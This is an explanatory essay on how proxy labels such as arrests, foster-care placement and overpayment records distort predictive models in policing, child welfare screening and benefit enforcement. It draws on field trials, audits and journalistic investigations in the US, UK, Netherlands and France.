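PredPol's founders also had evidence from real patrols. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported trials of the algorithm in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random choice decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from the division's own crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

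Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, summarise the effect on crime. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's boxes and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. They then used the trial to look at arrests. Across the three divisions, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested. Inside the boxes, the number of arrests rose sharply:

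| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. This is decent evidence against the fear that officers who know they are in a high-risk box will arrest people on weaker grounds. If that had happened on a large scale, arrests per crime should have gone up.

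Smaller effects would have been hard to detect. Arrests inside the boxes made up only about 3% of the three divisions' total on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days, so even a large change there would barely have altered the overall racial mix. Within the boxes, Black people made up 49% of arrests on analyst days and 56% on algorithm days, but with so few arrests the gap could easily be due to chance. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest.

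The comparison was also limited. According to The Markup (2021), the founders' point was that their software was no worse than human analysts. If flaws in the police records skewed both sets of predictions, the trial would show no difference between them. The trial also couldn't detect a slow feedback loop, because the software days and analyst days took place in the same divisions and added to the same records. Brantingham and colleagues say the trial can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with. They were cautiously optimistic about using the method elsewhere with the same kinds of data, but thought pessimism might be justified if police switched to data on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

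### When victims report unevenly

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether a system that uses only victims' reports avoids these problems. They started with a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime that year and whether they had reported it to the police. The district of Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city, 18%, but the lowest reporting rate, with only 13% of victims telling the police. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those had reported it. By the recording-rate formula, the police would know of victims amounting to 2.3% of the population in Usaquén and 3.6% in Kennedy, so Kennedy would look more dangerous even though a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

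The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots. It picked about a fifth as many as it should have in Usaquén and 26% too many in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. The simulation included no arrests or crimes discovered by police, so these errors came entirely from differences in reporting. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, made similar errors.

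Akpinar and colleagues then divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the model still often chose the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show where in the district the unreported crimes occurred. Many police forces couldn't make this correction, because the main American victim survey publishes reporting rates for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, but not for city districts.

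It isn't obvious which neighbourhoods in the United States a model trained on victims' crime reports would disadvantage. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. Such a model could send too many patrols to some Black neighbourhoods because residents report a larger share of assaults. Reporting also varies by type of crime, with victims reporting 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

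Researchers are still looking for ways to handle uneven reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area with others that have similar crime records to look for unusual reporting patterns, which an auditor could investigate. It doesn't try to estimate the missing crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates patrols in Baltimore. It assumes that the database contains every crime and that all neighbourhoods have the same reporting rate, and lists both assumptions as limitations.

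### Do arrests track offending?

The tools that courts and parole boards use to make forecasts about people usually predict rearrest. Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime the fairest such label, because officers have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this using millions of violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each record included the offender's race and whether the police made an arrest.

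Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with white offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), but very small for rape (27% and 25%). Much of the gap arose because police made arrests less often in places where more of the offenders were Black. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults. Around Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

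If a model trained on arrests in Tennessee had any field that revealed the city, it would therefore tend to rate a violent man in Memphis as safer than an equally violent man in Nashville. It would also underestimate the risk from rapists everywhere, because most rapes that police know about don't lead to an arrest.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the data. They also used a regression to try to isolate the effect of race, but the size and even the direction of the estimate changed depending on which crimes they included, so there is no single number for adjusting a risk score.

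The study covers only incidents known to the police that involved one victim and one offender. Some police agencies may have left out incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they were.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) emphasises evidence that arrests can overstate offending by Black people. By one estimate it cites, Black people are 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that officers are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. These findings and those of Fogliato and colleagues can both be true, because an officer can only decide whether to arrest a suspect once the police have found one, and in many robberies and assaults they never do. Arrests can thus understate offending by Black people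 for some crimes and overstate it for others, and a label that combines drug arrests with robbery arrests contains both errors.

With enough outside knowledge, statisticians can correct some of the error that comes from using arrests to measure crime. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat crime as an unobserved quantity and model how it leads to arrests. In their simulated example, their model predicted crime better than ordinary models, including one that left out how heavily police patrol each neighbourhood. But the analyst has to supply much of the information about how arrests happen. Without that information, the method can only show how much the predictions depend on the analyst's assumptions.

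### Why minor offences make a model look better

The practitioners' guide to COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use, defines recidivism as any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that, in theory, judges deciding on bail and boards deciding on parole want to know the risk of a violent crime. But arrests for violence are fairly rare, so there may be too few to train a good model. Designers can get many more examples by counting arrests for any offence.

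Training a model to predict any rearrest instead of violent rearrest can raise its measured accuracy without making it better at predicting violence. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people released from jail, half live in a heavily patrolled part of the city and half in a lightly patrolled part. Police rearrest 150 people from each half for violence. For any offence, including drugs and trespassing, they rearrest 1,600 people from the heavily patrolled half and 600 from the other. A model that knows only where each person lives has an AUC of 0.50 for violent rearrest, which is no better than guessing. Its AUC for any rearrest is 0.65, entirely because it predicts where the police patrol.

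Adding public drinking or vagrancy to a burglary forecast can raise its hit rate, the share of its predictions that come true. The model has many more events to predict, and officers tend to record these in the same few map squares because they keep going back there. But the forecast then sends patrols to places with a lot of public drinking. People who compare the two versions only by hit rate would choose the one with the added offenses.

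Minor offences can still help to forecast serious ones. In Pittsburgh, the researchers used other types of crime and emergency calls as leading indicators, but kept serious violence as the target. An indicator that doesn't help to predict serious violence then gets little weight. If minor offences are part of the target, predicting them correctly raises the model's score even if they are unrelated to violence.

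### What became of these systems, and what police use now

Most predictive policing products date from the 2010s. R Street Institute's 2026 series *What Works in American Policing* describes what happened to them. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes, the outcome the software was meant to predict.

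Chicago ended its heat list in 2019. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the first version and found that people on the list were more likely than others to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. The city's inspector general called the scores unreliable and objected that the programme attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to identify likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. The office settled a civil rights lawsuit in 2024 and agreed to end the programme permanently.

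American police still use forecasts, but usually as part of a larger set of tools. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and now includes prediction among its products. The R Street overview describes a trend towards opacity and doesn't name the outcome that SoundThinking's software predicts. It is more favourable to risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. This method is easier to inspect, but analysts still need recorded crimes to work out which features matter. New York's Patternizr helps analysts link burglaries, robberies and thefts that may have the same culprit, but doesn't forecast who will offend.

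Britain is expanding its use of crime forecasts. West Midlands Police has a model that predicts where knife crime involving people under 25 will occur. Officers consider its predictions alongside intelligence reports and past crime patterns when they plan patrols, according to the College of Policing. Notes de Seguretat's *Data-driven strategies to combat knife crime* (2026) reports that in 2026 the government put more than £26 million into patrols and surveillance in places with a lot of knife crime, using precise hot-spot maps from the Home Office. Other British projects have little to do with forecasting, such as the national hub described in IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026), which is meant to speed up investigations and paperwork.

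In August 2025, the British government announced a national crime map that will combine data from police, councils and social services. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype* gives its initial budget as £4 million, with a prototype due in April 2026 and a working system across England and Wales by 2030. A second phase is part of a £50 million research programme, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme*.

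*How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, published by UKRI, which funds the research, says the map should "detect, track and predict" concentrations of knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour. Police learn about these crimes in different ways. Victims report most of the thefts that police know about, but many women never report violence. Police usually learn of a stabbing because someone calls for help, but they find most hidden knives by searching people. If the designers count knife possession as knife crime, the map will partly predict where police search people. Anti-social behaviour is probably the easiest of the four to predict, because the same few places produce complaints week after week. Including it could make the map seem more accurate at finding serious violence than it is.

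## Foster-care placement as a stand-in for harm in child welfare screening

A neglected toddler can't call the police, so child protection agencies rely on teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours to report what they see. Agencies don't have enough staff to visit every family, and hotline workers often have only minutes to decide which reports need an investigation. Since August 2016, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have had help from a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool predicts which children a court will remove from home, as a stand-in for what the county wants to know, which is which children will come to harm.

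### From a phone call to a score

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county handles referrals, its term for reports. State staff sort the referrals first. The county must investigate any that allege abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it. The rest, about 85% of the referrals in the study, mostly allege neglect, and the county can choose how to handle them.

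A call screener reads the allegation and looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which links child welfare records with those of the jail, juvenile probation and other services. The screener recommends whether to investigate ("screening in") or not ("screening out"), and a supervisor approves the decision. Before 2016, screeners could see the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. They also almost never found out what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

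If the county screens a family in, an investigator has 60 days to complete an investigation, which includes visiting the home and talking to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigator may open a case, which can lead to monitoring or services. In the most serious cases, a court orders the child's removal. From 2010 to 2019, the county investigated 44% of neglect referrals, and 5.4% of all neglect referrals led to at least one child leaving home within three months.

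Screeners now also run the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. Each number covers 5% of the past cases that the developers used to set the scale. If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the computer selects an investigation by default, which supervisors can override. Investigators never see the score.

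### Why the developers dropped one of two targets

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes two models in the tool's first version. One predicted whether a child would go into foster care or another out-of-home placement within two years. The other predicted whether a child whom the county had screened out would be referred again within two years. Screeners saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the household. If an older child scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15, with no indication of whether it was a score for placement or re-referral.

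The second version, introduced in late 2018, predicted only placement. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping re-referral. Parents fighting over custody may report each other repeatedly, which gives their children high scores without showing that anyone is in danger. Referrals were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted them tended to over-represent Black children. Screeners thought calls with high re-referral scores often didn't need an investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

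The developers discarded the re-referral label after it failed a check against another institution's records. But the re-referral model had the advantage of learning from children whom the county had screened out. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, argue that a screener needs to know what would happen to a child without an investigation. The placement model learned only from children whom the county did investigate, who made up 45,801 of the 82,211 records. It predicts a more serious outcome than re-referral, but it predicts what happens after an investigation, when services may already have reduced the risk.

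One remedy is to train only on screened-out children. This works if there is no confounding, but it would leave few placements to learn from, because the county seldom removes a child from a family it hasn't investigated.

Analysts who ask an AI system to build a child welfare screening model may never be told about the effect of past decisions. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare data. When the prompt gave no hint, the first six models tested never accounted for this effect, while five newer models did so in 23% of their responses. In another 57%, the newer models mentioned the effect in their explanations but didn't account for it in their code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, almost every response handled the effect correctly.

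### Predicting the agency's own decisions

Foster-care placement is a decision by the child protection system. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge valid concerns that a model like theirs predicts the system's response instead of the danger to a child.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The judge's involvement makes the target somewhat independent of the agency, but judges rule only on the families the agency brings to court, and they rely heavily on evidence its staff gathered.

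In the recording-rate formula, s becomes the share of endangered children whom the system removes, and f becomes the share of children not in danger whom it removes. Both can vary with race. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research that found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If 4% of such calls about white children led to placement, 6.2% of such calls about Black children would lead to placement. The Allegheny tool doesn't use race as an input, but a model can learn some of this difference from fields that vary with race, such as a juvenile probation record.

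The score can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool led by the American Civil Liberties Union, asks how anyone can count its errors when it influences which children are removed. Suppose two children live in equally dangerous homes, but one scores 19 and the other 9 because only the first has a father who was once in jail. The county investigates the first family, finds drugs within a child's reach and asks a court to remove the child. Nobody visits the second family. Two years later, the records count both predictions as correct because only the first child was placed in foster care.

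This feedback loop is probably weaker than the one in predictive policing. Developers train the placement model only on investigated families, so a needless investigation that ends without a placement counts as evidence of low risk. Investigators also don't know the score, so they can't remove a child because of it.

The choice of label also affects how the county judges its staff. Allegheny County DHS reports that before it adopted the tool, nearly 50% of the lowest-risk cases were investigated, while a quarter of the highest-risk cases were not. Its charts rank cases by the tool's score. By that measure, a screener who declined to investigate a trivial complaint about a family with a long history would be counted as having made a mistake.

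On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS describes the score to the public more simply, as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county would like to predict harm, but a parent reading the page would not learn that the model predicts placement.

### What the hospital records show

To test whether the score also tracks harm, the developers linked the referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. They compared children who had a high-risk referral with the rest and reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. If 10% of the other children later visited the hospital with an injury, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16% of the high-risk children did.

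| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm category | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score helps predict injuries, although the developers did not train it to do so, but it is less informative about injuries to Black children. This could be because the removal of Black children depends less on danger and more on how agencies treat their families, though the hospital figures can't establish this. The second version was also slightly worse at predicting placement for Black children, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.77 for others.

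Vaithianathan and colleagues used childhood cancer as a placebo test. Maltreatment doesn't cause childhood cancer, so a score that picks out maltreatment should have an odds ratio near 1 for cancer. They found no strong correlation between the score and cancer, and concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

Their figures don't support so firm a conclusion. Among children who weren't Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), which is statistically significant and higher than the 1.60 for abuse injuries in the same group. For all children together, the interval for cancer runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which includes 1 but also the 1.46 for abuse injuries. Only the result for injuries in general, with an interval from 1.67 to 1.80, is clearly higher than the result for cancer, the placebo.

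The cancer result could be due to chance. Cancer is rare in children, and the 82,211 records concern only 46,507 children, so a few sick children with several referrals each could have a large effect. The linkage, which matched records by probability, may also have worked better for families with more paperwork, which would make high-scoring children appear to have more hospital visits of every kind. That would not easily explain the 0.90 for Black children, although that estimate is also very imprecise.

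Hospital records also have gaps. A child who is often hungry or left alone may never need emergency treatment, and most calls the tool scores are about neglect. Doctors' judgments can be biased too. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black, and to miss it if the child was white. Records of broken bones are therefore a better outside check on the tool than doctors' opinions about who caused the injuries.

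### Who decides what counts as a risky family?

The ACLU's researchers argue that choices developers treat as technical are policy choices. In a footnote, the tool's creators described a threshold for selecting input fields as "rather arbitrary" and based on trial and error. That threshold could have determined whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis affected the family's chance of being investigated.

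A larger choice was to give each household the score of its highest-scoring child. The audit describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the youngest, but the eldest child's score puts the family into the high-risk protocol.

This method makes larger families more likely to have a high score. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one child who scores that high. Real siblings tend to have similar scores, so the true figure is lower.

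When the auditors scored children individually, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. With household scoring, 33% of Black households were classified as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size didn't account for the difference, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children, and the auditors found that the tool sometimes performed worse when they tested it on households.

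Some input fields mark people permanently. A parent who has ever been in the county jail keeps that mark even without a conviction. The jail mark affected 65% of Black households in the data and 40% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without all such "ever-in" fields, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the juvenile probation data had an equally small effect. The county could therefore have left these fields out with almost no loss of accuracy by its own measure.

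The audit doesn't show that the extra households in the high-risk group were safe. Some may have contained children in danger. The auditors didn't compare the households with hospital records. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by publication.

In a 2024 paper, the county replied to its critics more generally. It reviewed discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, and concluded that their concerns "did not appear justified". It noted that the participants hadn't seen evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps in screening. It also stressed that staff make the final decision. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the early recommendations to investigate, and when a fault caused staff to see some wrong scores, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones.

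The county compares decisions made with the tool to decisions by screeners working without one, while the auditors compare the tool to other versions the county could have built. The tool can improve on the old system and still be harsher on Black households than it needed to be. The discussion groups also argued that the county should give the money to families instead, an objection that can't be resolved with screening statistics.

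Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued for the tool in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, saying that workers should not have to make some 15,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". AP reported that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores. The county's own paper acknowledges that screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighed them, and that some reran it with slightly different details to try to find out.

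### Did children come to less harm?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in a Colorado county. It tested a similar tool, by the same lead developer, that also predicted removal from home within two years. Teams of social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and they could see the tool's scores for a random half of households. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children.

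Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state. Children in the control group averaged 0.21 injury-related visits. When the tool was available, the average was 0.06 lower, a 29% reduction. The standard error implies a range of about 6% to 51%, so the tool probably reduced these visits, though it is uncertain by how much.

These results come from 3,431 children whose first referral was in the first year of the trial. Grimon and Mills had not planned to use this subsample, but chose it because children referred later had little follow-up time before the county made the scores available for everyone. The main results held when they included all the children. The tool also had no effect on hospital visits for cancer or COVID-19, which makes it less likely that families were simply avoiding the hospital.

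The improvement was greatest for the children who suffered most. Grimon and Mills estimate that about 20 fewer children were in the worst 1% on an index combining five kinds of hospital visit. Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change. They also found much smaller racial gaps in investigations of low-scoring children, but only 170 of the children were Black.

Other studies rely on outcomes that child protection agencies recorded themselves. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, with little change for the others. The children had fewer maltreatment referrals afterwards, and racial disparities did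 not widen.

Referrals may have fallen because fewer children were suffering. More placements could also reduce referrals, even if some placements were mistakes, because a neighbour can't report a family's treatment of a child who no longer lives there. The rise in placements is even harder to interpret because, if the score was trained on placements, as Allegheny's was, the supervisors' response to it would make its predictions look more accurate. The trial is good evidence that scores change decisions, but weaker evidence about harm.

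The evidence on race in Allegheny County is stronger. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect referrals from before and after the county began using the tool. Without it, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring referrals, it closed 65% of the gap, less than the 83% the county had quoted from an earlier draft of the paper. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted.

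The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by about half. This result was significant only at the 10% level when the control group was abuse referrals, which the tool doesn't affect. Part of the change seems to have come from investigating more white children with high scores, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families faced investigation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that the county made fewer mistakes with both white and Black children. They count a case as missed when the county screens a family out and a child enters foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. In an endnote, they concede that this measure assumes the system removes only true victims. They argue that the trend is still informative because the tool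 probably didn't change how often removals were wrong. That argument is reasonable for comparing years, but the measure can't show how many removals were justified. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool.

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, outside researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) found that removals within 180 days of an investigated neglect referral fell by 2.7 percentage points. Removals after abuse referrals also fell, by 1.5 points, which suggests that something other than the tool caused part of the drop. The researchers say they can't fully separate the tool's effect from those of new policies and the pandemic.

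Smaller effects are also possible. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a western American county where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families than afternoon teams but treated higher-risk families about the same, and the effect faded over time.

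### Why a flawed target can still help

A score trained on removals could prevent injuries because the Colorado teams using it got better at choosing among children with similar scores. The children they screened out later had less harm than those the control teams screened out, and investigators found injuries more often on the children they visited. The teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, and the total number of investigations didn't rise.

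Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with scores were more likely to mention siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

The teams also knew that the tool used a family's past and ignored the allegation in the current call. Training before the trial taught them that they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and that a high score didn't justify an investigation if the new complaint wasn't about abuse or neglect. Suppose two families with similar strings of old referrals both score 18. Today, one is reported by a caller annoyed about an untidy garden, and the other by a teacher who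 has seen a burn on a child's arm. A worker who thinks the score measures danger might treat both calls as urgent, while one who knows that it summarises history would send an investigator to the second family.

Giving the tool more control would probably have added little in Colorado. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did no better than they had with workers using the tool. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth and brought a modest benefit.

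In Allegheny County, high scores trigger an investigation by default, and Rittenhouse and colleagues credit this with much of the reduction in racial disparities. They had no outcomes from outside the child protection system, so it isn't clear whether the default also protected children from injury. A default may make screeners more consistent but also more dependent on the label.

The Colorado trial doesn't show that placement was the best target, because all the scores came from a model trained on removals. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have prompted a better discussion. They did test a rule that ranked children by predicted hospital harm instead, and found that it was unlikely to do better than the workers with the tool, possibly because hospital harm was hard to predict from the data they had.

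## Error, overpayment and fraud in benefit and tax enforcement

Benefit and tax agencies have an advantage over child protection agencies because an official can use a family's payslips, rent and bank statements to work out whether it received the right amount last year. The agency can do this for a random sample of files and get a fairly good measure of how often payments are wrong, but it is much harder to find out why they are wrong.

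An overpayment is money that a claimant received without being entitled to it. Fraud also requires intent. Some hypothetical cases show how the two can come apart:

| What happened | Overpaid? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| A man hides a cash job | Yes | Yes |
| A woman forgets to report that her partner has found work | Yes | No |
| An official enters a rent that is too high | Yes | No |
| A tenant forgets to report a rent increase | No, underpaid | No |

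An official can establish an overpayment with arithmetic, but a finding of fraud requires a judgment about what the person intended. If a database records both in one column, a model trained on it can't learn the difference.

### Rotterdam's single label

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, has about 30,000 people on welfare. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consulting company Accenture, to decide which of them to investigate. Journalists obtained the model, its code and, by accident, its training data. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how the system worked and how the journalists tested it.

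The model used 315 input fields, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors, and together they produced a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everybody by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

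The training data came from past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones, so a mother who forgot to mention a small gift would have had the same label as a man who hid a second income.

A model trained on records that count honest mistakes as fraud can send investigators to the wrong people. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 claimants, 20 commit fraud and 280 make honest mistakes, perhaps because they struggle to read official letters. In another group of 1,000, 80 commit fraud and 100 make honest mistakes. The recorded fraud rate is 30% in the first group and 18% in the second, so the model ranks the first group as higher risk, although four times as many people commit fraud in the second.

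Something like this may have happened in Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, marked everyone as having poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran both through the model. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group when they were marked as having poor Dutch. This could be because people with poor Dutch make more accidental mistakes, but it could also come from past investigators' choices about whom to check. The city withheld individual people's labels, so the journalists couldn't determine the cause.

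Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. A label that includes honest mistakes is reasonable for that purpose, provided the city treats them as mistakes. Some of the people the city selected only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators entered the homes of others, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

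The model wasn't very good at finding breaches of either kind. The city's evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found one in roughly 32%, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

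### What the training sample implies

About half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had a "yes fraud" label, compared with 21% in the random checks. The city had combined random samples with people from themed investigations, such as one of young men in one neighbourhood, and people the model itself had selected. Some of the investigations had followed anonymous tips. This is the selective labels problem again, since nobody knew what investigating the other claimants would have found.

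If the extra breaches had been spread evenly over all kinds of people, analysts could have limited the damage by rescaling the scores, so that 0.5 meant a risk of about 21% and 0.6 a risk of about 29%, without changing the ranking. But investigators chose different kinds of people in different ways. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of women who enter the data through tips while men enter through themed investigations. Suppose 21% of each group have broken a rule, but 60% of tips turn out to be right and 30% of themed investigations find a breach. The model would rate women as twice as risky as men.

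Some groups hardly appeared in Rotterdam's data, which included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size. Even if those 52 had been randomly selected from young claimants, the margin of error on their breach rate would have been about 14 percentage points either way. Yet age was by far the most important field in the model, and young people got the highest scores.

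Rotterdam retrained its model every year on new investigations, including those the model had prompted, which could have created a feedback loop. The city had code to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it had not used this code. It changed the input fields four times but never had a separate label for honest mistakes. It suspended the model in 2021, after its own later assessments found bias that it couldn't remove.

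A Dutch research dataset has the opposite problem, because it codes everyone without a repayment claim as lawful. An authority can demand repayment only after it has noticed an overpayment. Undetected overpayments, like unrecorded neglect, therefore count as zeros, and a model trained on the data would learn from them as examples of honest claims.

### France's random checks

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, oversees family allowances, housing aid, income support and other payments to 13.8 million households. Its local offices began using a new risk model in January 2026. The model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 in total over at least six months, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

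This label doesn't mention fraud, and CNAF says that almost all its checks look for mistakes in what people declare. The exceptions are checks by a national unit for serious fraud. Amnesty International (2024), which criticises the model, quotes a 2022 press release in which the agency also referred to errors and the risk of overpayment.

CNAF trained the model on 12,000 files that staff had checked in 2022 and 2023. The agency chooses files for these checks at random to estimate how common errors are among all claimants. France's national audit office examines whether the sample is representative, because CNAF's accounts depend on it. In the sample, 18% of files met the definition of a long and large overpayment.

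In a random sample, a household's chance of being checked doesn't depend on its neighbours' suspicions, an official's hunch or last year's risk score, so if single mothers have a higher overpayment rate in these files, it isn't because the agency checked more of them. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years, so the checks the model prompts don't become its next training data.

Random selection doesn't help with mistakes that the checks miss. An inspector can easily find an undeclared salary in employers' data but may never discover that a claimant cleans houses for cash. The label would then capture undeclared salaries more reliably than undeclared cash earnings, even in a perfect sample.

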